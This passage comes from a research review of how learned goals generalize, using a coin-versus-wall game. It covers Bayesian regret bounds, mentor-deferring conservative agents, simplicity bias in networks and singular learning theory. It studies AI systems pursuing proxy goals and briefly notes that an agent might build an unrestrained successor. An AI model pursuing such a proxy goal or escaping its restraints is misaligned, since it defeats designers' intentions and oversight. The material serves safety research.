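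### One costly error

The bound on total loss still holds when the inputs change, but the entire loss can fall on a single input. Suppose again that the learner has only the two hypotheses, with weights of 16/17 for the wall and 1/17 for the coin. Its regret relative to the coin hypothesis can never exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Both hypotheses predict every training level perfectly, so the learner loses nothing in training, however many levels there are. At the first ledge, the right answer is the coin. The learner gave that answer a probability of 1/17, so it loses 4.1 bits, the entire amount that the bound allows. The answer also rules out the wall hypothesis, so the learner loses nothing more after that.

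The theorem holds exactly, even though the learner was badly wrong the first time it mattered. A bound of 14 bits allows the learner to make 14 predictions at even odds, or to give a probability of 1 in 16,384 to a single event that then happens. Log loss also doesn't measure harm, so the same 4.1 bits could correspond to a missed coin or, in a more serious application, to something irreversible.

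Even total regret can be large for a learner that must commit to one answer, such as an agent choosing what to do at a ledge. Log loss lets a predictor hedge by giving some probability to each outcome. If the loss is instead the number of wrong guesses, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which Solomonoff induction gets every digit wrong, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Such a sequence is very contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally, but it shows that the regret theorem does not hold when the loss counts wrong guesses.

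How much a learner hedges also depends on its objective. After a long run of zeros, a Solomonoff predictor that treats all its data as one sequence gives almost no probability to a 1, because its regret is measured against short programs and none of them specifies exactly when the run will end. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this with a predictor that starts afresh in each episode and uses earlier episodes only as background data. The probability this second predictor gives to a 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however long the run of zeros. Restarting gives a separate regret bound for each episode, which offers some protection when conditions change, but it also multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of episodes.

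### Agents that hand over control

An error at the ledge would matter less if the agent noticed that the situation was unlike its training. A Bayesian learner can sometimes do this, because its hypotheses agree on the training levels and disagree at the ledge. With odds of 16 to 1, it is certain about every training level but only 94 percent sure at the ledge, and that drop in confidence can be detected. With the 20-bit gap from the PAC-Bayes example, however, the agent would run under the ledge with apparent confidence, because a posterior shows disagreement only between hypotheses that still have appreciable weight.

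Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that takes less probable hypotheses seriously. It has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that designers already trust. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a share β of the total.
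2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across these models.
3. It lets the mentor act if even the best worst case is zero. It may also do so if a model of the world and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from its beliefs, suggest that the mentor would do considerably better.

In the coin game, one model might predict a reward for touching the coin, and the other a reward for touching the wall. Suppose the agent only has time to reach one of them. If β is 0.90, the wall model alone covers enough of the probability, so the agent runs to the wall. If β is 0.95, the agent has to include the coin model too. Either choice then earns nothing in the worst case, so the agent hands over to the mentor. On the training levels, both models predict a reward for the same behaviour, so the agent continues without the mentor.

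Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Designers don't need to describe the event in advance.

The proof uses almost the same device as the dogmatic prior: a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, this model fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so no amount of experience lowers its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. Here, the underdetermination that lets a proxy goal survive training preserves a model that gives the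 agent a reason not to cause the event.

This guarantee requires the agent to be very pessimistic. The theorem bounds the probability of failure by (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the warning model. If that weight is 2^(−20), a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be within about one hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model starts with a much higher probability. They also assume that the agent's models include the true model of the world, and their results on performance hold only in the long run.

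*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long period of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward, averaged over the future, falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

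Stopping complexity measures novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and halts at exactly the present moment. "Halt at the first level where the coin is away from the wall" is a short program, so the first ledge is very novel. An ordinary training level, say the 7,316th, usually has no short description. When a short program identifies the present moment, the universal prior gives noticeable weight to hypotheses on which everything changes now, including those with disastrous rewards. The agent therefore hands over at the first ledge, provided L is large enough. Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the L the theorem requires.

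The agent also lets a mentor take over for periods that start at random, so that it can learn. The chance of starting one falls from 10 percent at step 1,000 to 1 percent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with the best of several mentors at almost all steps, and they bound how quickly this happens, which the earlier paper did not. They also show that the agent hands over to a mentor for safety only a finite number of times in expectation over its whole lifetime. If the mentor collects the coin at the first ledge and the reward arrives, the agent gets the informative level that its training lacked.

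Designers often penalise an agent for departing from a predictive model of a trusted person's policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty is no longer reliable for an advanced agent if the predictive model is Bayesian. Such a model is unsure what the trusted person would do in a new situation, so it may give some probability to things the person would never do. The paper proposes that the agent should instead avoid anything the trusted person might not do, and reports evidence from a fine-tuned language model that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice.

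Both agents that hand over control avoid all novelty, even when it is harmless. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent may be unable to achieve things its mentors can't, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint. Their agent is also impossible to compute. They suggest that existing machine learning methods could be adapted to build something like it if neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction well.

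## Whether trained neural networks behave like Bayesian learners

A simplicity prior can predict what a network will do at the ledge only if it describes that network. Training usually starts from random parameters, which produce some functions far more often than others, and these frequencies can serve as the prior. A Bayesian forecast then assumes that random parameters favour simple functions, and that training finds each function that fits the data roughly in proportion to how often random parameters produce it.

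### The map from parameters to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis study the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. Many parameter settings give the same function, so drawing parameters at random is very different from drawing functions at random.

A function that needs only a few of a network's neurons can be produced by far more parameter settings than one that needs them all. Suppose a network has seven inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron has seven incoming weights, a threshold and one outgoing weight, and each of these 90 numbers can take four values, one of which is zero. If a function needs only two of the neurons, the outgoing weights of the other eight can be zero. Their remaining 64 numbers then have no effect, so at least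 4^64 settings, or about 3 × 10^38, produce this function. If another function needs all ten neurons and an exact value for every number, only the order of the neurons can change, which allows about 3.6 million settings.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also use a more general result. If a map has a short description and sends many inputs to the same output, a random input produces the output x with probability at most

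2^(−aK(x) + b)

Here K(x) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. This upper limit implies that any very probable function must be simple, but it doesn't prove that a particular network has very probable functions.

### Measuring the bias in small networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such strings. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally probable, a sample of that size would almost certainly have contained no function twice. According to the curve that fitted the counts, the most common function made up about 1 percent of the sample.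 The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

They measured simplicity by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads the string of answers from start to finish. All the highly probable functions had low complexity. More probable functions also tended to have shorter minimal logical formulas, so the finding doesn't depend on one measure. For a larger network and 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, they used the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images whose label can change when the image is slightly altered. Labellings with a low ratio were again more probable.

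*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this bias toward simple functions explains the networks' success by varying its strength. In networks with tanh activation functions, a wider spread of random initial weights weakens the bias. The researchers trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training inputs did no better than chance.

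The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but it was too weak because complex functions are so numerous. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−K), each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 are together 2^40, or about a trillion, times as probable as functions of complexity 20, although any one of them is much less probable.

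Many policies count as "go to the wall", because they can differ in when the figure jumps or how it gets past an enemy. Predicting whether a network will learn this goal likewise requires adding up the probabilities of all these policies, and the length of the goal's shortest description may be a poor guide to that total.

The strength of the bias also depends on the architecture. In networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, Mingard and colleagues found that the spread of the initial weights made hardly any difference. Damien Teney and colleagues examined random networks of various designs in 2024. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that most of the parameter space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Because it is not always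 low, a simplicity prior measured on one design may not suit forecasts about another.

### Simplicity in language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for the same preference in larger models and messier data. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online advertising, arranged the numbers as image pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, even though the tables had no spatial structure. The trained networks could also compress most data sets' labels well below their original size.

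For language models, the researchers defined a simple language of arithmetic expressions that generate sequences of numbers, and measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the shortest expression that produces it. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and this preference was stronger in larger and better versions of the model. GPT models with random parameters also preferred simple continuations, so the architecture must contribute something to the preference, although trained models could also have learned it from text written by people.

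Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask what the complexity is measured relative to. An expression language for number sequences doesn't determine whether "go to the wall" is simpler than "go to the coin". The experiment also measured how simple a model's output is, and a complicated rule can produce simple output. Predicting goals requires knowing how simple the rule that connects situations to actions is.

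Ebtekar and colleagues review arguments from 2025 and 2026 that a language model learning from examples in its prompt makes roughly the predictions of Bayesian inference, or even of Solomonoff induction. This kind of learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model could update its predictions almost perfectly within a prompt even if the training that might have given it a proxy goal was nothing like Bayesian updating. Other researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to make them approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that success on new inputs can't come from such data alone, and they recommend measuring the bias of architectures before training.

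### Does gradient descent sample from the prior?

Researchers normally train large networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. They don't draw parameters at random until one setting fits, but Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent samples close to uniformly from the settings with no training error.

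With that assumption, they could use the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let P(U) be the share of random settings that fit all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected true error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

If one random setting in 10^217 fits 10,000 levels and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 5 percent. Settings that produce "go to the coin" and those that produce "go to the wall" both count towards P(U), so this bound doesn't distinguish the two goals either.

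The assumption that trained networks behave like Bayesian learners needs evidence. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how gradient descent with a constant step size moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the time it spends at different points approximates a Bayesian posterior. But this analysis covers only the neighbourhood of one optimum, so if the coin and wall policies lie in distant parts of the parameter space, it doesn't give the probability that training ends near one rather than the other.

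Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared whole functions instead. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using the same 10,000 images but new random starting parameters each time. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 test images. Each distinct set of 100 labels counted as one function, so about 10^30 functions were possible. They modelled the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian process, which random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide, and drew a million samples from it.

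The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The two methods typically gave each function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.88 percent for gradient descent and 1.61 percent for the Bayesian sample. The researchers found similar agreement with several variants of gradient descent, and on film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing. They concluded that the prior mainly determines what training finds, and the details of the training algorithm have a smaller effect.

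This is probably the best evidence for the Bayesian picture, but it can be read more modestly. The researchers also found that some test images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If so, two methods that agree about how hard each image is will also agree about the probability of a whole set of labels. That is still a real similarity, but less surprising than a match among 10^30 unrelated possibilities.

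### Guessing parameters until they fit

A more direct test is to draw random parameters until a network fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, calling it "guess and check", and also tried other methods that don't follow gradients. On very small training sets, they found test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill much more of the parameter space than those that don't. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are so common.

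Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that part of this result came from a poor choice of initial weights. They fit networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8 percent for guess and check. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified all 16 images correctly, and training practically stopped. With standard initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change. So at least in this experiment, gradient descent found solutions far from typical of those that fit the 16 images.

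Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data made the difference. Guess and check is too slow with hundreds of images, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each of which could take only two values. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training images.

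| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

For digits, gradient descent's advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. It also shrank in most of their other comparisons, though not at every step. This would explain why Peleg and Hein saw a large difference with 16 images and Mingard and colleagues saw a small one with 10,000.

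Network size also matters, but researchers disagree about how. Peleg and Hein found that increasing width improved gradient descent but had little effect on random guessing, while increasing depth made both worse. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, random guessing usually did somewhat better in wider networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, random guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. There seems to be no general rule yet for how closely training follows the prior.

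Random guessing can provably work in large networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose parameters are chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can also fit the data, the error is at most about wdWD/n, apart from constants and logarithms. For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, which has about 9 million parameters, and a small network of width 10 and depth 3, wdWD is 300,000. The number of examples required therefore depends partly on the size of the smallest network that fits the data, which nobody has to know in advance. The proof resembles the count of idle neurons above, in that each small network corresponds to a huge volume of large ones that compute nearly the same function.

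Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee applies equally to a network that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a preference for small networks is related to, but not the same as, a preference for short programs, and that its consequences for practical training methods are not yet known.

### Easy features and the order of training

A preference for simplicity can cause a system to fail. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. Either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied almost entirely on the digit, which is easier to recognize. When the researchers replaced the digits with random ones, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs were still enough to determine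 the label.

This fits the premise that networks prefer simple functions, but it counts against the further assumption, common in work on generalization, that the simple function is also the one people want. A network that used only the digit would score very well on new images from the training distribution. Similarly, an agent could learn to rely on a wall instead of a coin if the wall is easier to detect.

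Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian updating in that its result can depend on the order of the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each example, and the product is the same in any order. Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters produced by the previous step. A network that learns one task and then another often loses much of its skill at the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it does not happen in exact Bayesian updating on the combined data. An agent that trains for a long time on ordinary levels before encountering a few ledges might also end up with a different goal from one that encounters the ledges first. Comparisons that use one fixed data set throughout training, such as those of Mingard and colleagues, cannot reveal these effects.

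Designers of language-model agents usually start with a model pretrained on a vast amount of text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning. The prior for the reinforcement learning stage depends on the pretrained parameters, so how often random parameters produce each function no longer describes it.

### From test images to the ledge

These experiments provide limited evidence about goals. Nearly all of them measured either performance on new examples from the training distribution or functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, and they used supervised learning, with a correct label for each example, rather than reinforcement learning.

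*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* defines two networks as having the same function if they give the same labels to the 100 test images. Under this definition, if the test set were 100 ordinary levels of the coin game, "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" would count as a single function. Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling could assign that function exactly the same probability and still divide it between the two goals in very different proportions.

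Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the volume hypothesis. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the inputs used to evaluate it as well as on the training set, so the volume of "solutions that generalize well" is undefined until someone chooses those inputs. The settings that do well on ordinary levels include some with each goal, whereas those that do well on ledges all have the same goal.

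Their finding about data size may not carry over to the ledge either. The results of random sampling became more like those of gradient descent as the number of training images grew, but the training and test images were of the same kind. Adding ordinary levels doesn't help distinguish the coin from the wall, so in choosing between them an agent may be more like the networks trained on 30 images, for which the training algorithm made the greatest difference.

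Even the best agreement so far is too rough for some forecasts. A factor of ten is small compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, but it matters when two goals are almost equally simple. If the prior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the wall and training can shift them by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the chance that the agent goes to the coin could be anywhere from 0.6 to 38 percent. The same uncertainty would hardly matter with the 20-bit gap in the earlier PAC-Bayes example.

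The seven-input networks would allow a closer test. Suppose training uses only the 64 inputs on which the first bit is 1 if exactly one of the next two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The rules "copy the first bit" and "answer yes if exactly one of the next two bits is 1" then agree on every training input and disagree on all the others. Researchers could sample enough random parameter settings to estimate how often each rule comes up before training, then train thousands of networks to see how often each rule results. This would test the Bayesian forecast on the inputs left out of training, which are few enough to check completely.

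## Singular learning theory: how the posterior chooses between solutions

Counting how often random parameters produce a rule gives that rule's probability before training. Singular learning theory describes how the probabilities of a network's parameters change as data come in. Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. In the coin game, the theory implies that training levels that fit both goals equally well can still shift the odds between them.

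### Why neural networks are singular

A straight line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and changing either gives a different line. Statisticians call such a model regular. As data accumulate, the posterior over its parameters approaches a bell curve around the best setting and keeps narrowing. For this to happen, exactly one setting must minimize the expected loss, and the loss must curve upward from it in every direction. Watanabe (2024) explains in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that all other cases are singular.

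Suppose a toy network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it outputs abx. If the right output is 2x, every pair with ab = 2 is a perfect solution, and these pairs form curves. If the right output is always 0, a or b has to be 0, and the perfect solutions form two crossing lines. Where the lines cross, either a or b can change without affecting the output, but not both at once. A bell curve around a single point can't describe these shapes.

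Real networks have similar freedom. Doubling the weights and threshold that feed a ReLU neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, calls such rescalings the boring part because they exist throughout the parameter space. The theory becomes interesting because some solutions have more freedom than others.

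### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this freedom near a solution. A lower value means more freedom. (The best joint error in the theory of changed inputs has the same symbol, but the two are unrelated.)

Murfet gives an example with ten parameters. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter, λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight parameters appear in the sum, the other two can vary freely, and λ is 8/2 = 4. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and for a singular one it is usually less.

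The general definition uses the volume of the settings near a solution that have a loss within t of the solution's own. As t shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ. Halving t therefore divides the volume by 2^λ, which means λ is the number of bits it takes to halve the remaining error. If the loss is w², the settings within t lie between −√t and √t, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, and λ is only 1/4.

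Unlike the VC dimension, λ can differ between two solutions in the same hypothesis class, so it could differ between "go to the coin" and "go to the wall". It also differs from description length, because a low λ can reflect tolerance for errors as well as brevity. Murfet compares this to giving someone instructions, where short instructions are no use if the slightest slip ruins the result. The description lengths of 10 and 14 bits in the earlier simplicity prior example therefore don't give the two goals' values of λ.

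### Free energy

The posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on how well its settings fit the data and on how many of them fit well. To combine the two, one multiplies the prior density of each setting by e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of samples, and adds up the results over the region. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total, so a region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives

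free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × ln n

The loss here is that of the region's best setting. In the standard theory, it is the average log loss, measured with natural logarithms.

The second term follows from the volume definition. If a setting's loss is t higher than the best setting's, its weight is e^(−nt) times as large, so settings with t well above 1/n contribute little. The remaining settings have a volume roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm gives the term λ × ln n. The formula leaves out a term in ln ln n and a constant that includes the effect of the prior.

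### Comparing two solutions

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to a simple solution that does something unintended and a complex one that does what the designers want. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by ΔL and its coefficient is lower by Δλ. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

ln(odds of simple to complex) ≈ Δλ × ln n − ΔL × n

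The simple solution is more probable as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / ΔL

Since n / ln n grows without limit, the posterior eventually favours the more accurate solution. Before that, it can favour the simpler one even if only the intended behaviour minimizes the expected loss.

Suppose the generator in the coin game puts the coin on a ledge in one level out of 1,000, and each missed coin counts as a loss of 1. "Go to the wall" then has a loss 0.001 higher than "go to the coin". Suppose also that the coefficient of "go to the wall" is lower by 5, an invented number. The ratio of the coefficient difference to the loss difference is 5/0.001 = 5,000, and n / ln n reaches 5,000 at about 54,500 levels.

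| Training levels, n | 5 × ln n | 0.001 × n | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 10 | 5 quadrillion to 1 for the wall |
| 50,000 | 54.1 | 50 | 60 to 1 for the wall |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | even |
| 60,000 | 55.0 | 60 | 150 to 1 for the coin |
| 100,000 | 57.6 | 100 | 3 quintillion to 1 for the coin |

Between 50,000 and 60,000 levels, the posterior moves almost entirely from one goal to the other. Researchers call this abrupt change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. By the crossing point, the generator has produced about 55 ledges, and each missed coin has reduced the odds of the wall goal by a factor of only about 2.7.

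The exact crossing depends heavily on the inputs. If ledges are ten times as rare, it moves to about 671,000 levels. If the constants the formula leaves out favour the coin by 10, it falls to about 43,400.

### When the losses tie

In the original coin game, the generator never produces a ledge, so ΔL is zero. The odds are then proportional to n^Δλ, and the posterior favors the solution with the lower coefficient at every large n. If the wall's coefficient is lower by 5, each doubling of the number of levels from the same generator multiplies the odds in its favor by 2⁵ = 32.

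This is consistent with the earlier result that ambiguous levels leave the odds at 16 to 1. Both follow from Bayes' rule, but the earlier hypotheses were two fixed rules that fitted every level perfectly. Here, each goal corresponds to a region of parameter space where most settings fit only approximately. Each new level reduces the weight of these approximate fits, and does so faster where λ is higher. If each goal instead had a solid block of settings that all fitted perfectly, both coefficients would be zero and the odds would stay constant.

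Many separate regions may produce the same goal. Watanabe shows that combining K regions gives a free energy at most ln K below that of the best one. A million equally good regions therefore lower the free energy by at most 13.8, while a coefficient gap of 5 makes a difference of 46.1 at 10,000 levels. The number of regions can matter with moderate amounts of data, but with enough data the posterior still favors the lowest coefficient.

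The formula doesn't determine which goal has the lower coefficient. That depends on the network and the training levels, and researchers have to calculate or measure it.

### Transformers that generalize first and memorize later

To measure λ, researchers start from a trained network and take many small, noisy training steps that keep the parameters nearby. They average the rise in loss over these steps and multiply it by a factor that depends on the sample size. A small rise means that many nearby parameter settings are almost as good as the trained one.

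*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study networks that could learn either of two solutions. The researchers trained small transformers (2.65 million parameters), the kind of network behind language models. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs, each with an input x of eight numbers and an output y. A hidden rule with eight weights, which the researchers called a task, determined y apart from some noise. The transformer had to predict each y from the earlier pairs in the sequence.

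The tasks came from a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 across runs, and one further run drew a new task every time. A transformer could do well by memorizing the M tasks and working out which one applied. It could also use ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the pairs and also works for new tasks. Memorizing gives a lower training loss for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

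The fully trained transformers behaved like the memorizing solution with up to 128 tasks, and like ridge regression with 362 or more. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression during training, then rose again as the transformer specialized in the tasks it had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that changes over training, with training steps playing roughly the role of n. In their account, ridge regression comes first because it is simpler, and the more accurate memorizing solution later replaces it.

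Their estimates of λ mostly support this explanation. The coefficient of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalization began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers hadn't expected, and they suspect that the transformers memorized incompletely. The theory also implies that transformers should eventually memorize any finite number of tasks, yet those trained on 362 or more never switched away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether these transformers lacked capacity, needed more training, or differ from Bayesian learners in some deeper way.

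*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar sequence for Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. The network briefly learns a solution that works for new chains, then switches to one that memorizes the training chains. This switch requires a network that can express both solutions. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that some simplified models can't express the memorizing solution and so can't reproduce the switch.

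In these experiments, the simpler solution worked on new tasks, and further training made off-distribution behaviour worse. In the coin game, however, the simpler solution may be the proxy goal. A lower coefficient therefore doesn't show that a solution will generalize as its designers want.

### From loss to regret

The original theory is about predicting data rather than choosing actions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended it to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* by replacing loss with the policy's expected regret. Since the data may come from earlier versions of the agent, they weight each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the same actions than the policy that generated it.

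They proved that, to leading order, the free energy is again n times the regret plus λ × ln n. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This assumption holds if actions have predictable effects and the network can express an optimal policy. For a solution that isn't optimal overall, such as "go to the wall" when some levels have ledges, researchers also have to check a condition on the variance of the regret estimates.

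The crossing also depends on the scale of the reward. In the example above, missing the coin reduced the reward by 1. If it reduced the reward by 10, as in the real CoinRun, the regret gap would be 0.01 and the crossing would fall from 54,500 levels to about 4,200. Elliott and colleagues include a constant in the posterior that can offset a change in reward scale, but the theory doesn't determine its value.

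The researchers simplified the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a mouse looks for cheese, by removing the inner walls to leave an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The maze has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They trained agents with 12 combinations of cheese placement and discount rate, the factor that makes later rewards count for less, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each.

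Training often went through long plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret. The table gives the average coefficients for 25 agents trained with cheese placed randomly in 60 percent of episodes.

| Stage | What the agent does | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
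| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The coefficient rose as the regret fell, as the theory predicts. In the second stage the agent pursued a proxy goal, and if training had stopped there, it would usually have gone to the corner rather than the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be an example of a simpler policy being learned in place of a better one.

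This is the most direct evidence so far that λ is related to learned goals, but it comes from a very small environment. The researchers chose the settings in the table because they produced two transitions most often. With some other settings, agents skipped the second stage. The coefficient also fell gradually during the last stage, although the policy barely changed, so the same goal can have different coefficients depending on how the network implements it.

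### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse doubts that the theory explains why networks generalize. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with parameters is determined by its prior over those parameters and the map from parameters to functions. The main theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so they can't explain why one particular kind of model has a useful bias. They show that the posterior favors solutions with a low λ, but a low λ needn't mean a simple function.

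Skalse gives the example of a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to x⁴. One parameter gives the constant term, a product of two gives the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The learner is trained on a single point. Skalse argues that it would favour x⁴ over simpler polynomials that also fit, because more parameters can vary around x⁴ without changing the function.

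The example doesn't seem to work. Watanabe's rules for sums and products imply that each of the five terms contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not it is zero. If the data cover enough inputs to determine the polynomial, λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial in the class. But the general point doesn't depend on this example. In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agreed that one could build a learner in which a complicated function had a lower λ than a simple one. Murfet explained that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a function from scratch, while λ measures how much it takes to refine parameters that are already almost right.

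Murfet also separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalize at all, and Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people care about. Murfet wrote that the theory is far from answering the second question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

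Another participant gave a reason to expect simpler functions to have lower λ in neural networks. If a network with three neurons generated the data, a network with four can fit them with one neuron switched off. The spare neuron leaves extra freedom, which lowers λ, whereas data from a four-neuron network leave no such freedom. Skalse accepts that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but points out that this is a fact about networks that doesn't follow from the theorems.

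Skalse would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replies that this is also a study of singular models, so it can count as part of singular learning theory. He also suggests a table listing what researchers want to know alongside the theory's current results.

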